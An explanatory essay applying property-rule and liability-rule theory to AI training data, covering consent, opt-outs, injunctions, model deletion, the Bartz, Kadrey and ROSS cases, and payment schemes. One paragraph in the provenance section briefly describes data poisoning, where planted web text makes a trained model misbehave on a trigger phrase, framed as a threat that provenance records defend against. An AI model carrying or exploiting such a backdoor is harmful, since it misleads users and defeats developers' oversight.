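# Property Rules and Liability Rules for AI Training Data

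## Entitlements, consent and payment: the background

Property rules and liability rules are two ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, nobody may take the right without its holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take it without asking, as long as they pay a price set by a court, a tribunal or a statute. Legal scholars first applied the distinction to pollution, road accidents and the compulsory purchase of land. Economists and lawyers now also apply it to the books, pictures, recordings and computer code used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers are the companies and groups that train these models, and a model's training corpus is all the material used to train it.

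Suppose a novelist discovers that her book is in Books3. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), this collection holds 196,640 full-length books from an unauthorised source on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The makers of the Pile, a larger dataset used to train several language models, included Books3 partly to help with "coherent storytelling". Nobody asked the novelist for permission or paid her. The economist Joshua Gans mentions in a footnote to *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that Books3 includes at least one of his own books.

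She can ask two questions about this. The first is who gets to decide whether a developer may train on the book. The second is what protection comes with that power: can its holder wait for any price she likes, or must she give way to anyone who pays a price that somebody else has set? People tend to confuse the two, but owning the book settles only the first. A farmer whose field lies in the path of a new motorway owns the field, but she cannot stop the road from being built there.

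### Four rules

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave the two questions their standard form. They called the law's answer to the question of who decides an "entitlement". It determines which of two parties prevails when their interests conflict. The law cannot avoid giving an answer, because without one the stronger party wins, and a state that appears to stay out has still made a choice. For example, if developers may train on novels freely, the police will still stop an author who breaks into a data centre to delete her book, so the state is enforcing an entitlement that the developers hold.

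A state must then choose how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, officials decide who holds it and leave the price to the parties. Under a liability rule, officials also set the price, even if the holder would have asked for more.

Calabresi and Melamed developed this using the example of a factory owner, Taney, whose smoke drifts over his neighbour Marshall. Legal writers of the time recognised three solutions: Marshall could get a court order against the smoke, Taney could carry on and pay damages, or Taney could pollute at will until Marshall paid him to stop. But two possible holders of the entitlement and two kinds of protection make four combinations. In the missing one, Marshall may stop the smoke if he compensates Taney. If we put the novelist in Marshall's place and assume for now that she still owns the rights in her book, the four rules are as follows.

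1. The owner may refuse. A developer who wants the book has to come to her, and she can turn down any offer for any reason, including a plain dislike of AI.
2. The developer may use the book and must pay. If she would have wanted $5,000 and the tribunal sets $50, she gets $50. The payment can take several forms, from damages after the event to a fixed statutory rate.
3. The developer may use the book freely. She can still try to keep it out of the corpus, but only by paying the developer whatever the developer will accept.
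4. The owner may stop the use by compensating the developer. A tribunal works out what the developer loses by leaving the book out, and she can exclude it for that sum.

The fourth rule seems strange when applied to a book, and Calabresi and Melamed conceded that courts would rarely impose it in smoke cases. When thousands of neighbours would enjoy the clean air, each has reason to let the others pay for it. This problem is smaller when one owner wants one book kept out of training, since she gains the most, but it returns if novelists as a group want all fiction kept out. The rule is most appealing when the party being stopped was there first. Calabresi and Melamed's example was a factory that burned cheap coal before anyone built the expensive houses nearby. A developer would be in much the same position if it trained a model while the law allowed it and owners later gained a right to object.

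### A right that its holder cannot sell

Most creators do not keep all their rights. A novelist often transfers hers to a publisher, which then becomes the rightsholder, the party that can refuse a developer or accept its payment. Calabresi and Melamed's remaining category, the inalienable entitlement, bears on her position. The law does not let the holder of such an entitlement sell it, even to a willing buyer.

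A statute could give every creator a share of whatever developers pay for training, and void any contract in which a creator signs the share away. The publisher could still own the copyright, negotiate with developers and turn them down, but it could not keep all the proceeds. Such a right could accompany either a property rule or a liability rule, because the money might come from a licence that the publisher agreed to or from a rate that a tribunal imposed. The right would be worth nothing if developers could use books without paying.

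Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons for forbidding a sale that both sides want. The sale may hurt third parties in ways that nobody can price. People may want to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did at the mast, or a legislature may judge that it knows better than they do. The Ulysses argument fits the novelist best. She signs her contract when she needs the advance, and perhaps before anyone knows what training rights are worth, so she might welcome a law that stops her from selling them cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed also warned that a ban on sale redistributes wealth, whatever its official justification. A publisher that cannot buy the whole right will probably offer a smaller advance. Authors whose books developers want would still gain overall, but those whose books attract no licence fees would just receive less money.

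### Coase's argument

The choice among the four rules would matter much less if bargaining cost nothing. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase showed this with a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, he must pay the farmer $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him the same under either rule, so in both cases he keeps it only if it earns more than $3.

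The same reasoning applies to the novel. Suppose that bargaining is free and the tribunal gets its figures exactly right. In the first case, training on the novel is worth $500 to a developer and costs the novelist $200 in lost sales. In the second, it is worth $200 to the developer and costs the novelist $500.

| Rule | Worth $500 to the developer, costs her $200 | Worth $200 to the developer, costs her $500 |
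|---|---|---|
| The owner may refuse | Training; developer pays her $200 to $500 | No training; nobody pays |
| The developer may use and must pay | Training; developer pays her $200 | No training; nobody pays |
| The developer may use freely | Training; nobody pays | No training; she pays $200 to $500 |
| The owner may stop the use by compensating | Training; nobody pays | No training; she pays $200 |

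Training goes ahead only if it is worth more than it costs, and the decision is the same in every row of a given column. The rows differ in who pays. In the left-hand column, the total gain is always $300, but the novelist ends up as much as $300 better off if she may refuse and $200 worse off if the developer may use the book freely.

Behind the arithmetic is Coase's claim that harm runs in both directions. Protecting the farmer hurts the cattle-raiser, so the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm. On this view, the novelist's veto also harms others, including the developer and the people who would have used a better model. Many authors will find it odd to count a developer who took a book without asking as a victim. Coase was looking for the arrangement that produces the most value and set questions of equity aside, so his argument does not answer an author who thinks she has a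 moral claim to decide whether her book is used.

Calabresi and Melamed accepted the argument with the qualification that what people will pay depends on their wealth, which includes their entitlements. A novelist who would not consent for less than $500 may not have the $200 it would take to keep her book out of the training data. If she doesn't, the developer trains on it after all, which changes the bottom half of the right-hand column. Bargaining still exhausts the possible gains from trade, but it starts from a different distribution of wealth and can lead to a different outcome.

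Coase himself made the larger qualification, calling costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". He listed what a real bargain requires: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. When they exceed the gain from a deal, the deal does not happen, and the initial legal rule determines what gets used as well as who pays.

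Transaction costs may be very high for training data. Gans assumes in his economic model that developers and owners cannot negotiate before training, because there are too many works, it is hard to tell how much any one of them improves the AI model, and bargaining has its ordinary frictions as well. He limits this assumption to large general-purpose models and thinks negotiation may be possible where a system draws heavily on a few identifiable sources. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, drew a more hopeful lesson from Coase. It suggested in its comments to the Copyright Office that if existing rights make bargains between owners and developers too expensive, some new form or allocation of rights might make them cheaper.

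### What happens to a book in training

Copyright gives the novelist control over only certain acts involving her book. The main one here is copying, so her position depends on what a developer physically does with the text. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the path from training data to a model's output into eight stages and find copyright questions throughout.

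The developer first acquires the book. It may collect text from websites with automated tools, buy a licence, or download a ready-made dataset, and some developers have used well-known pirate libraries. Software then converts the files, filters out poor material and duplicates, and cuts repetitive passages, sometimes including the author's name and the copyright notice. Finally, the developer mixes several datasets and may draw on favoured ones more often, so that the same work appears more than once. For example, the finished Pile dataset contains multiple copies of many documents from Books3.

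Training begins when the developer copies the corpus to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random. The training software compares the model's prediction with the actual text, shifts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer, and repeats this across the corpus. The model is meant to learn general patterns, but sometimes it learns one so specific that it can reproduce a passage from the corpus, which researchers call memorisation. Duplicates in the corpus and repeated training on the same example both appear to make memorisation more common.

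The U.S. Copyright Office considered which of these steps count as copying. In its view, downloading, moving, converting and modifying the files "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", even if the developer deletes the dataset afterwards. Whether the batches count is less certain, because a copy has to last for more than a moment. One American appeals court found that software in a computer's working memory lasted long enough, since a technician could use it to diagnose faults. Another found that television data did not last long enough in a buffer that held each piece for no more than 1.2 seconds. ICLE thinks that even very short-lived copies could count in training, because a machine can process a work far faster than a person can.

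The most contested question is whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. Google told the Office that they do not. News and music publishers responded with examples of models that produced articles or lyrics almost word for word. The Office took a middle position. It reasoned that if a model can output a close copy of a work that the user did not supply, the work must be in the weights in some form, and there is "a strong argument" that copying those weights copies the work. Anyone who downloads and redistributes such a model might then infringe too, even if they never saw the training data. It is unclear how often models memorise works in this way. Meta pointed to a study in which one language model had memorised about one per cent of its training data. The Office replied that one per cent may not be trivial, because the dataset, the Pile, has more than 200 million documents.

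The Copyright Office's views do not bind any court. It issued them in a pre-publication version in May 2025 and had not published a final version by mid-2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026).

### Two exceptions to the owner's control

Copying is unlawful only if no exception covers it. Fair use is a defence in the US Copyright Act (*Limitations on exclusive rights*) that excuses some copying without permission, for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Courts apply it case by case and weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value.

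If the defence succeeds, as it did for training in two federal courts in California in 2025, the developer may use the book freely. If it fails, the novelist holds the entitlement, and the court's remedy determines how well that entitlement protects her.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) has two text-and-data-mining exceptions, which let people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. Article 3 covers scientific research by research and heritage organisations, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers any user and any purpose unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, for instance in machine-readable form.

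Under Article 4, a developer may use the novel freely until its owner objects, and after that it needs her permission. Under Article 3, she cannot object, and member states need not arrange any payment for her. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* attributes the lack of required payment to the legislators' expectation that the harm would be small. The same novel is therefore subject to different rules for different users. Calabresi and Melamed thought this normal. A private buyer, for example, needs a homeowner's consent, but the government can take the same house for a price. A developer that took the novel from Books3 would also have trouble meeting the condition of lawful access, whether or not the owner had opted out.

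### Why the origin of data matters beyond copyright

None of these rules helps the novelist unless someone can find out that her book was in the corpus. That requires provenance, a record of each item's source, the terms on which the developer obtained it, and any changes to it. Curation tends to destroy such records, most obviously when it strips out names and copyright notices. Developers would have reasons to keep provenance records even if copyright did not exist.

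One reason to record the source of every training document is to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text on web pages that developers are likely to collect, so that a model trained on it misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. A developer with this record can trace the planted pages and remove everything else that came from the same source. Without it, the developer has to search an enormous corpus for text designed to look ordinary.

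Personal data raises a similar problem, because models can memorise people's details just as they can memorise novels. Given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", one image model produced a nearly identical version of a portrait from its training data. A model could reproduce a home address or a medical record in the same way. If someone asks a developer to remove their data, the developer needs to know which datasets contain it and which models were trained on those datasets. By then, other companies may have built on the models. Perplexity and Nvidia, for example, both further trained Llama 3 after Meta released its weights to the public.

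Provenance also affects how much people can trust a model's test results. Researchers test models on questions with known answers, and those questions circulate online, both in the tests themselves and in articles and forum posts about them. If they get into the training corpus, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. A dated record of what the developer collected lets an evaluator check whether the corpus contains the test questions, or choose questions written after collection ended.

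## Consent: when a right over training data is a property rule

Whether a novelist has a property rule depends less on the wording of her right than on the choice a developer faces before it copies her book. She has one if using the book without her consent would cost the developer so much, or courts and regulators would stop it so reliably, that the developer would rather ask. If the worst the developer faces is a bill for what a licence would have cost, it has little reason to ask first, and she has a liability rule in practice even if a statute forbids training without permission.

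Suppose training on a novelist's book is worth V to a developer, the developer would lose S if she sued and won, and the chance of that is p. Using the book without permission then costs the developer pS on average. If she would accept a licence fee L, and finding her and drawing up a contract would cost a further t, the developer asks permission if L + t is less than pS. If she refuses at any price, the developer leaves the book alone only if pS is greater than V. This second condition is harder to meet than the first, because no developer would spend more than V in total to get a licence.

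Suppose copying the novel is worth $500 to a developer and costs the author $200 in lost sales, and she has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, suing and winning. If a court would award her the $200, the developer expects to pay $20 on average, so it copies the novel. It would copy even if she were certain to find out, sue and win, because $200 is less than $500. With a one-in-ten chance, the award would have to exceed $5,000, or twenty-five times her loss, to deter the developer from copying without her consent.

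### Opt-in and opt-out

Opt-in licensing passes this test if courts enforce it firmly. A developer needs permission for every work, and an owner's silence counts as refusal. Under opt-out, the system in Article 4 of the EU directive, a developer needs permission only if the owner has reserved her rights. An owner who has objected gets the same protection under both systems, and whether that protection amounts to a property rule depends on p and S.

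Opt-in and opt-out rules differ in how they treat owners who say nothing. Some of these owners would happily agree to training, while others do not know that they can reserve their rights or that they inherited any. Opt-in keeps all of their works out of training, while opt-out lets them all in. Opt-out also requires an owner who objects to do so in time and in the right place. An objection made after training does not change the finished model unless the law makes the developer retrain it. A reservation in the code of her publisher's website does not appear on a copy that a reader has posted elsewhere.

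Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a paper on legal liability for training, that a developer loses the protection of Article 4 if it ignores a valid reservation. They cite a 2024 ruling in which a Hamburg court treated downloading images for a training dataset as copying. The defendant, the German nonprofit LAION, still won because the court applied the exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out.

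In December 2026, it was still undecided whether Article 4 covers the training of large language models. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, had sued Google over the use of its articles by the chatbot Gemini. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether training copies works and, if so, whether Article 4 excuses the copying. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), he called the training questions "hypothetical and, thus, inadmissible" because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

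*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) nevertheless takes the provisional view that training involves copying and that the text-and-data-mining exception can cover it. If the Court adopts this view in a later case, European owners will have a veto over commercial training only where they have reserved their rights. The opinion advises the Court to concentrate on the chatbot's answers, which can infringe a separate right of press publishers if they reproduce an article's wording so recognisably that users no longer need the original. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) lists scraping past a paywall as the other way to infringe that right.

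An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. The Court had not yet ruled when *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) discussed the opinion on 23 November, and two more Hungarian cases on generative AI were also pending.

### Orders to stop

A court order is the most direct way to enforce a refusal, since a developer that defies one is in contempt of court. American courts once issued such orders almost automatically when a patent owner won. The Supreme Court ended this practice in eBay v. MercExchange (2006).

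MercExchange held a patent on a method of selling goods online. After failing to agree a licence with eBay, it sued and won before a jury, but the trial judge refused to grant an injunction ordering eBay to stop using the method. An appeals court reversed that decision, applying the general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected both courts' reasoning. It held that an owner who wants an injunction must show that she has suffered irreparable injury, that money cannot adequately compensate her, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. The Court added that it had treated copyright the same way, and the Copyright Act provides only that a court "may" grant an injunction.

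If a court finds infringement but denies an injunction, the infringer can continue the use by paying an amount the court sets, so only a liability rule protects the owner's right.

Owners of training data may find the eBay conditions hard to meet. Justice Kennedy, joined by three other justices, thought damages might be enough where the invention is a small component of a product and its owner uses the threat of an injunction as leverage. One novel is likewise a very small component of a language model. An owner who has already sold licences to other developers will also struggle to show that money cannot compensate her, although the Court warned judges not to treat willingness to license as decisive.

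The novelist who turns down every developer on principle has a better claim to a property rule. If judges reason this way, they will give a property rule to owners who would never sell and a liability rule to those who were only negotiating the price. This makes some sense, but it gives every owner a reason to insist that she would never sell.

### Orders to delete a model

A developer that has to delete a trained model loses what it built as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained orders requiring such deletion in cases about personal data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users while telling them it was off unless they turned it on. The settlement required the company to delete the face data it had derived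 without consent and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children without their parents' permission.

In the test, S is now the cost of the model. A developer may value someone's holiday photos at pennies, but if it trains on them without consent, it risks losing everything it spent on training. It would probably rather ask for consent, even if it thought the FTC was unlikely to notice.

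However, the people in the photos do not control this sanction. The FTC decides whether to seek it, and the people in the photos cannot sell the company permission to keep the model afterwards, as a plaintiff who wins an ordinary injunction could. Both companies were also small compared with today's leading developers, and a regulator might hesitate to destroy a model that millions of people rely on.

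Copyright has a similar remedy, because American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether this remedy extends to a model depends partly on whether its weights contain copies, which is disputed. Utsunomiya and colleagues think remedies may have to reach the model itself in some cases. They also argue that a developer cannot escape liability by filtering the model's outputs or by "unlearning" (adjusting a trained model to remove the influence of particular data). They think this holds even if unlearning makes the model behave exactly as if it had never been trained on a particular book, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the book, just as a thief who returns the goods has still committed theft.

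This argument is sound on liability, but it assumes that unauthorised training infringes copyright, and two American judges have rejected that assumption on the facts before them. It also leaves the remedy open, because a judge who accepted every step could still find deleting a model disproportionate and award money instead.

### Damages that work like a ban: Bartz v. Anthropic

Damages can deter infringement as an injunction would if they are large enough. In most countries, copyright damages are based on the owner's loss or the infringer's profit. American law also offers statutory damages, which do not require proof of either. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

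In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) records that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, beginning with Books3 in early 2021. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 a new employee sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

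Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and buying the same title later would not cancel Anthropic's liability. The authors had argued that unlicensed training deprived them of a market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but he held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

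The authors therefore had strong protection against piracy but none against training. A developer that fears the damages can buy the books at the price any reader would pay, and the author earns nothing if the copy is second-hand. Even a ruinous penalty does not lead a developer to ask for the owner's consent if it can get the work cheaply and lawfully another way.

The penalty did lead to a payment. Alsup let the three authors represent a class of owners whose claims eventually covered 482,460 works. The minimum award for that many works is about $362 million, and the maximum about $72 billion. Kluwer Copyright Blog calls this "bet-the-company" litigation and offers that as the reason Anthropic settled after winning on training.

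Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees and other costs. By default, the author and publisher split each book's share equally. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, owners had claimed about 91 per cent of the books (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026).

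*Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), by the authors' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, sets out the other terms. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries in the case, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. It does not have to destroy any models, and it certified that it had used no material from those two libraries in a commercial model. The settlement covers only past acts. It gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and owners can still sue over what its models produce.

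The table applies the test to these sums, again for a book worth $500 to a developer that estimates its chance of losing in court at one in ten.

| What the developer pays for the book if it loses | Average cost of copying | Does it respect a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| The author's lost sales, $200 | $20 | No |
| Statutory minimum, $750 | $75 | No |
| Bartz settlement, about $3,000 | $300 | No |
| Top of the ordinary range, $30,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
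| Maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

The settlement sum starts to deter once the chance of losing exceeds one in six, and for a large developer the chance may well be higher. A class action combines hundreds of thousands of claims, so one set of leaked or disclosed emails can expose the company to all of them.

Statutory damages also depend on timely copyright registration. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* explains that the settlement covered so few of the seven million copies because many files were duplicates or were not books, and many titles had no US copyright registration. An owner who did not register in time can usually claim only her actual loss or the infringer's profits, which may be small and hard to prove. Two novels from the same pirate library can therefore have very different protection. Foreign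 authors are more likely to have the weaker protection, because their own countries do not require registration.

### Kadrey v. Meta and Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors. Meta had also downloaded pirated books, and one employee had called Library Genesis "essential" to matching the best models. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training and excused both as fair use, whereas Alsup had judged the downloads separately.

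Chhabria thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, and that this would make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors. Kadrey and his fellow plaintiffs still lost before Chhabria because they had not produced meaningful evidence of such harm. Meta could use their books freely, but on Chhabria's reasoning an author with better evidence might win the right to refuse such use.

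The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for lawyers, had wanted to use Westlaw. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* recounts that Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence and that ROSS got around the refusal through a contractor, LegalEase. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 training memos, drawing on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors.

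On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that ROSS had no fair use defence for 2,243 of these headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Opinion of the Court*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS used a rival's material for a very similar purpose to compete with that rival. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objected that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

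The ruling may not help novelists much, because ROSS's system only retrieved passages from existing court opinions, and the court stressed that the system was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect an early test of the ruling's reasoning in the pending cases.

ROSS asked for consent, and Thomson Reuters said no. ROSS judged that copying was worth the risk anyway, so the threat of liability was too weak to enforce the refusal. It was the cost of the lawsuit that stopped ROSS. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that ROSS shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the expense of the litigation. The appeals court ruled more than five years later. Thomson Reuters could afford to fight for that long, but a novelist could do so only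 if a law firm took her case for a share of any winnings.

### A new exclusive right

American authors thus have no clear right to stop a developer from training on a book it has bought. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training, and contrasts it with proposals for levies and compulsory licences. The learnright is the clearest case of a new property rule for training data, because developers would need permission even if nothing they did counted as copying in the traditional sense.

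Copyright has always let people learn from a work without asking. Malone and Pasquale (2026) argue in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* that this bargain relied on the limits of human learning, since nobody could absorb thousands of artists' work at once and produce endless variations on it. AI removes those limits, so they would add learning by machines to the six exclusive rights that American copyright owners already have. If they are right, Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren fails, because schools cannot produce writers at a comparable speed or scale.

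Supply and demand would set the fees. Creators could license through brokers or through a clearinghouse like ASCAP, which collects performance royalties for American songwriters. Malone and Pasquale also propose three means of enforcement. Mandatory audits of training data and rewards for whistleblowers would raise the test's p, the chance that a developer gets caught, and penalties well above the licence fee would raise S.

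The proposal is weaker than it first appears because creators would have to "opt in" to protection. Malone and Pasquale say this would keep works that nobody thought worth registering from clogging the system. But a developer could then train freely on any unregistered work. Despite the "opt in" label, a creator's silence would count as consent, as it does under the European opt-out.

The second difficulty is fair use, which limits all six existing rights. If Congress only added a seventh, developers could still raise the defence that succeeded in Bartz and Kadrey. The statute would also have to rule out fair use for training, or at least narrow it.

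### The moral case for consent

Nearly 10,000 writers put their names to *Don't Steal This Book*, which Malone and Pasquale describe as empty apart from those names. Writers who join such protests object partly that developers profit from their work and share none of the proceeds. A liability rule could address that objection, perhaps more cheaply than a veto.

Consent matters most to a writer who objects to the use itself. She may think that chatbots will ruin her profession, or she may not want her writing to help a company she despises. Paying her does not resolve the objection and may make it worse, because she becomes a supplier to a project she opposes. On this view, the work expresses who she is and what she thinks, so she should decide what it helps to build. Her reasons need not persuade anyone else, just as she can already turn down a film adaptation because she dislikes the director.

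French law gives some weight to this kind of objection by letting an author withdraw a work from her publisher, even after publication, if she first compensates the publisher for its loss. This resembles the fourth of Calabresi and Melamed's rules, under which the owner can stop a use by compensating the user.

But the argument from control has limits. Copyright has never let an author forbid a hostile review or a parody. A bigger problem is that the power to refuse often belongs to someone other than the author. Kluwer Copyright Blog searched the Bartz works list and found roughly 20,000 titles for the publisher Wiley and 19,500 for HarperCollins. If a publisher holds the training rights, a property rule lets it license the book over the author's objection. To protect the author's conscience, the right would have to stay with her when she signed the publishing contract.

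Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, reject the whole approach. They argue that copyright exists to encourage creation, citing the US Constitution, which authorises it "To promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Once someone has written a poem, any number of people can use it at almost no cost. Restricting its use is therefore a loss, which society accepts only to encourage people to write poems. They add that the law often lets people profit from others' ideas without paying. The Velvet Underground earned nothing from the later bands they influenced, and the parents of AI engineers have no claim on AI companies' profits.

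They then apply this principle to training. If AI writes bad poetry, readers will keep buying human poems, and poets need no protection. If it writes good poetry cheaply, the state has no reason to encourage human poets by restricting AI. This argument omits the cases in between. A model's verses may be worse than a poet's and still replace the greetings cards and advertising copy she writes to pay her rent, because they cost almost nothing. She might then stop writing the poems that the model cannot match. Chhabria's concern about flooded markets is similar.

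Goldstein and Salib allow that AI might master every existing style but be unable to invent a new one, in which case poets would need some reason to keep inventing. They suggest that the law could protect only provably novel works, or that developers could get the works they need by paying people directly to write them. Direct payment works well when a developer knows what it wants, but it is less useful to a novelist who spends four years on a book before anyone, including her, can tell whether it is original.

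Their examples about fairness work better against a demand for a share of the profits than against a claimed right to refuse. The Velvet Underground had no right to stop other bands from sounding like them, while a novelist can already stop many uses of her book. But if encouraging creation is copyright's only purpose, the case for a new veto is weakest for books already in print, since a right granted now cannot have encouraged anyone to write them. A learnright limited to future works would avoid this objection, but it would protect none of the books in the Bartz settlement.

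## Compensation: the forms a liability rule can take

Writers whose books are already in print may have a good case for payment even if their case for a new veto is weak. But lawmakers and scholars have proposed liability rules that differ widely in what a novelist would get. She might receive compensation for lost sales, a small yearly sum from a collecting society, or nothing, because the money would go into a fund for new films.

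The schemes differ in who sets the price, when they set it, what they base it on, and whether payment depends on which works the developer used. A court awarding damages, for example, sets the price after the harm and bases it on one owner's loss. A legislature can set the price as a percentage of revenue before anyone trains a model, and the payment then hardly depends on whose books are in the corpus.

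Free use is not a liability rule, because the developer owes nothing for training. An ordinary tax that funds culture is not one either. If a government taxes AI companies and spends the money on theatres, a novelist whose book was used for training has no more claim to the money than anyone else, so her position is the same as under free use. A levy differs from such a tax because it gives creators or rightsholders a claim to the proceeds, though some proposals are borderline.

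### Damages after the harm

Joshua Gans has proposed that developers pay only once the harm is visible. Creators could not stop developers from training on any content they want. After a model's release, a creator whose losses exceeded a threshold could make the developer pay her lost profits. Gans's *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* defines lost profits as what she would have earned had the AI not existed, minus what she earns now.

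Suppose the threshold is a fifth of a creator's income, and a novelist would have earned $20,000 this year without the model. If she earns $18,000, she bears the $2,000 loss. If she earns $14,000, the developer owes her $6,000, because in Gans's version a creator who crosses the threshold recovers her whole loss, not just the excess. Increasing her loss from $3,900 to $4,100 would raise her compensation from nothing to $4,100, so both sides have good reason to dispute the figures when a claim is near the threshold.

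Gans does not set a specific threshold. In his formal model, the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps developers in business, though a higher one would save the cost of handling small claims. He also thinks the likelihood of harm explains why the law leaves human learners alone. Someone who answers questions online about every television series she has watched is doing much the same thing as a chatbot, but she is very unlikely to cost the studios any sales.

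A statute that awards lost profits would have to say what the creator's actual profits are compared with. In Gans's model, the harm comes from users who get something close to the original from the AI system and so do not buy the original. But a thriller writer may also lose readers to large numbers of machine-written thrillers to which her own books contributed almost nothing. Her loss is large compared with a world without the model but very small compared with one in which the developer trained the same model without her books, and either figure would be hard to prove. The first comparison would pay her for competition as well as copying, while the second would mostly help creators whose work the model reproduces or closely imitates.

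Gans returned to the proposal in "Permission to Learn", an essay in the Network Law Review (28 October 2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, sets out the proposal's terms. Statutory damages would no longer apply to copies made for training, so a creator could recover only her actual losses. The scheme is meant to apply while licensing markets develop, and Gans would judge those markets as they stood when the developer used the work. He accepts that the payments would require legislation, but he also offers the scheme as a way for courts to assess market harm in fair use cases. He has submitted a brief on this point in the litigation that The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others brought against OpenAI.

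Brinsa objects that a court can hold that training is fair use, but only Congress can create the payments creators would get in return. If the court acts and Congress does not, creators lose their claim over training and get nothing for it. The worry is fair, although courts could create part of the arrangement themselves by denying fair use where a model causes serious market harm, refusing an injunction, and awarding the owner her actual loss. But they could not abolish statutory damages, so an owner who had registered her copyright in time could still claim far more than Gans would allow.

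Gans admits that his scheme overrides the moral case for consent and suggests that an opt-out might restore it. An opt-out would require developers to trace individual works, which he expects will take further technical development.

### India's mandatory licence

A statutory licence fixes the terms for everyone in advance. In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee on AI and copyright, and in December the committee recommended such a licence in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). Most of the technology companies and groups it consulted had instead wanted an exception that would let developers train without paying, and all the content industry representatives had wanted voluntary licensing.

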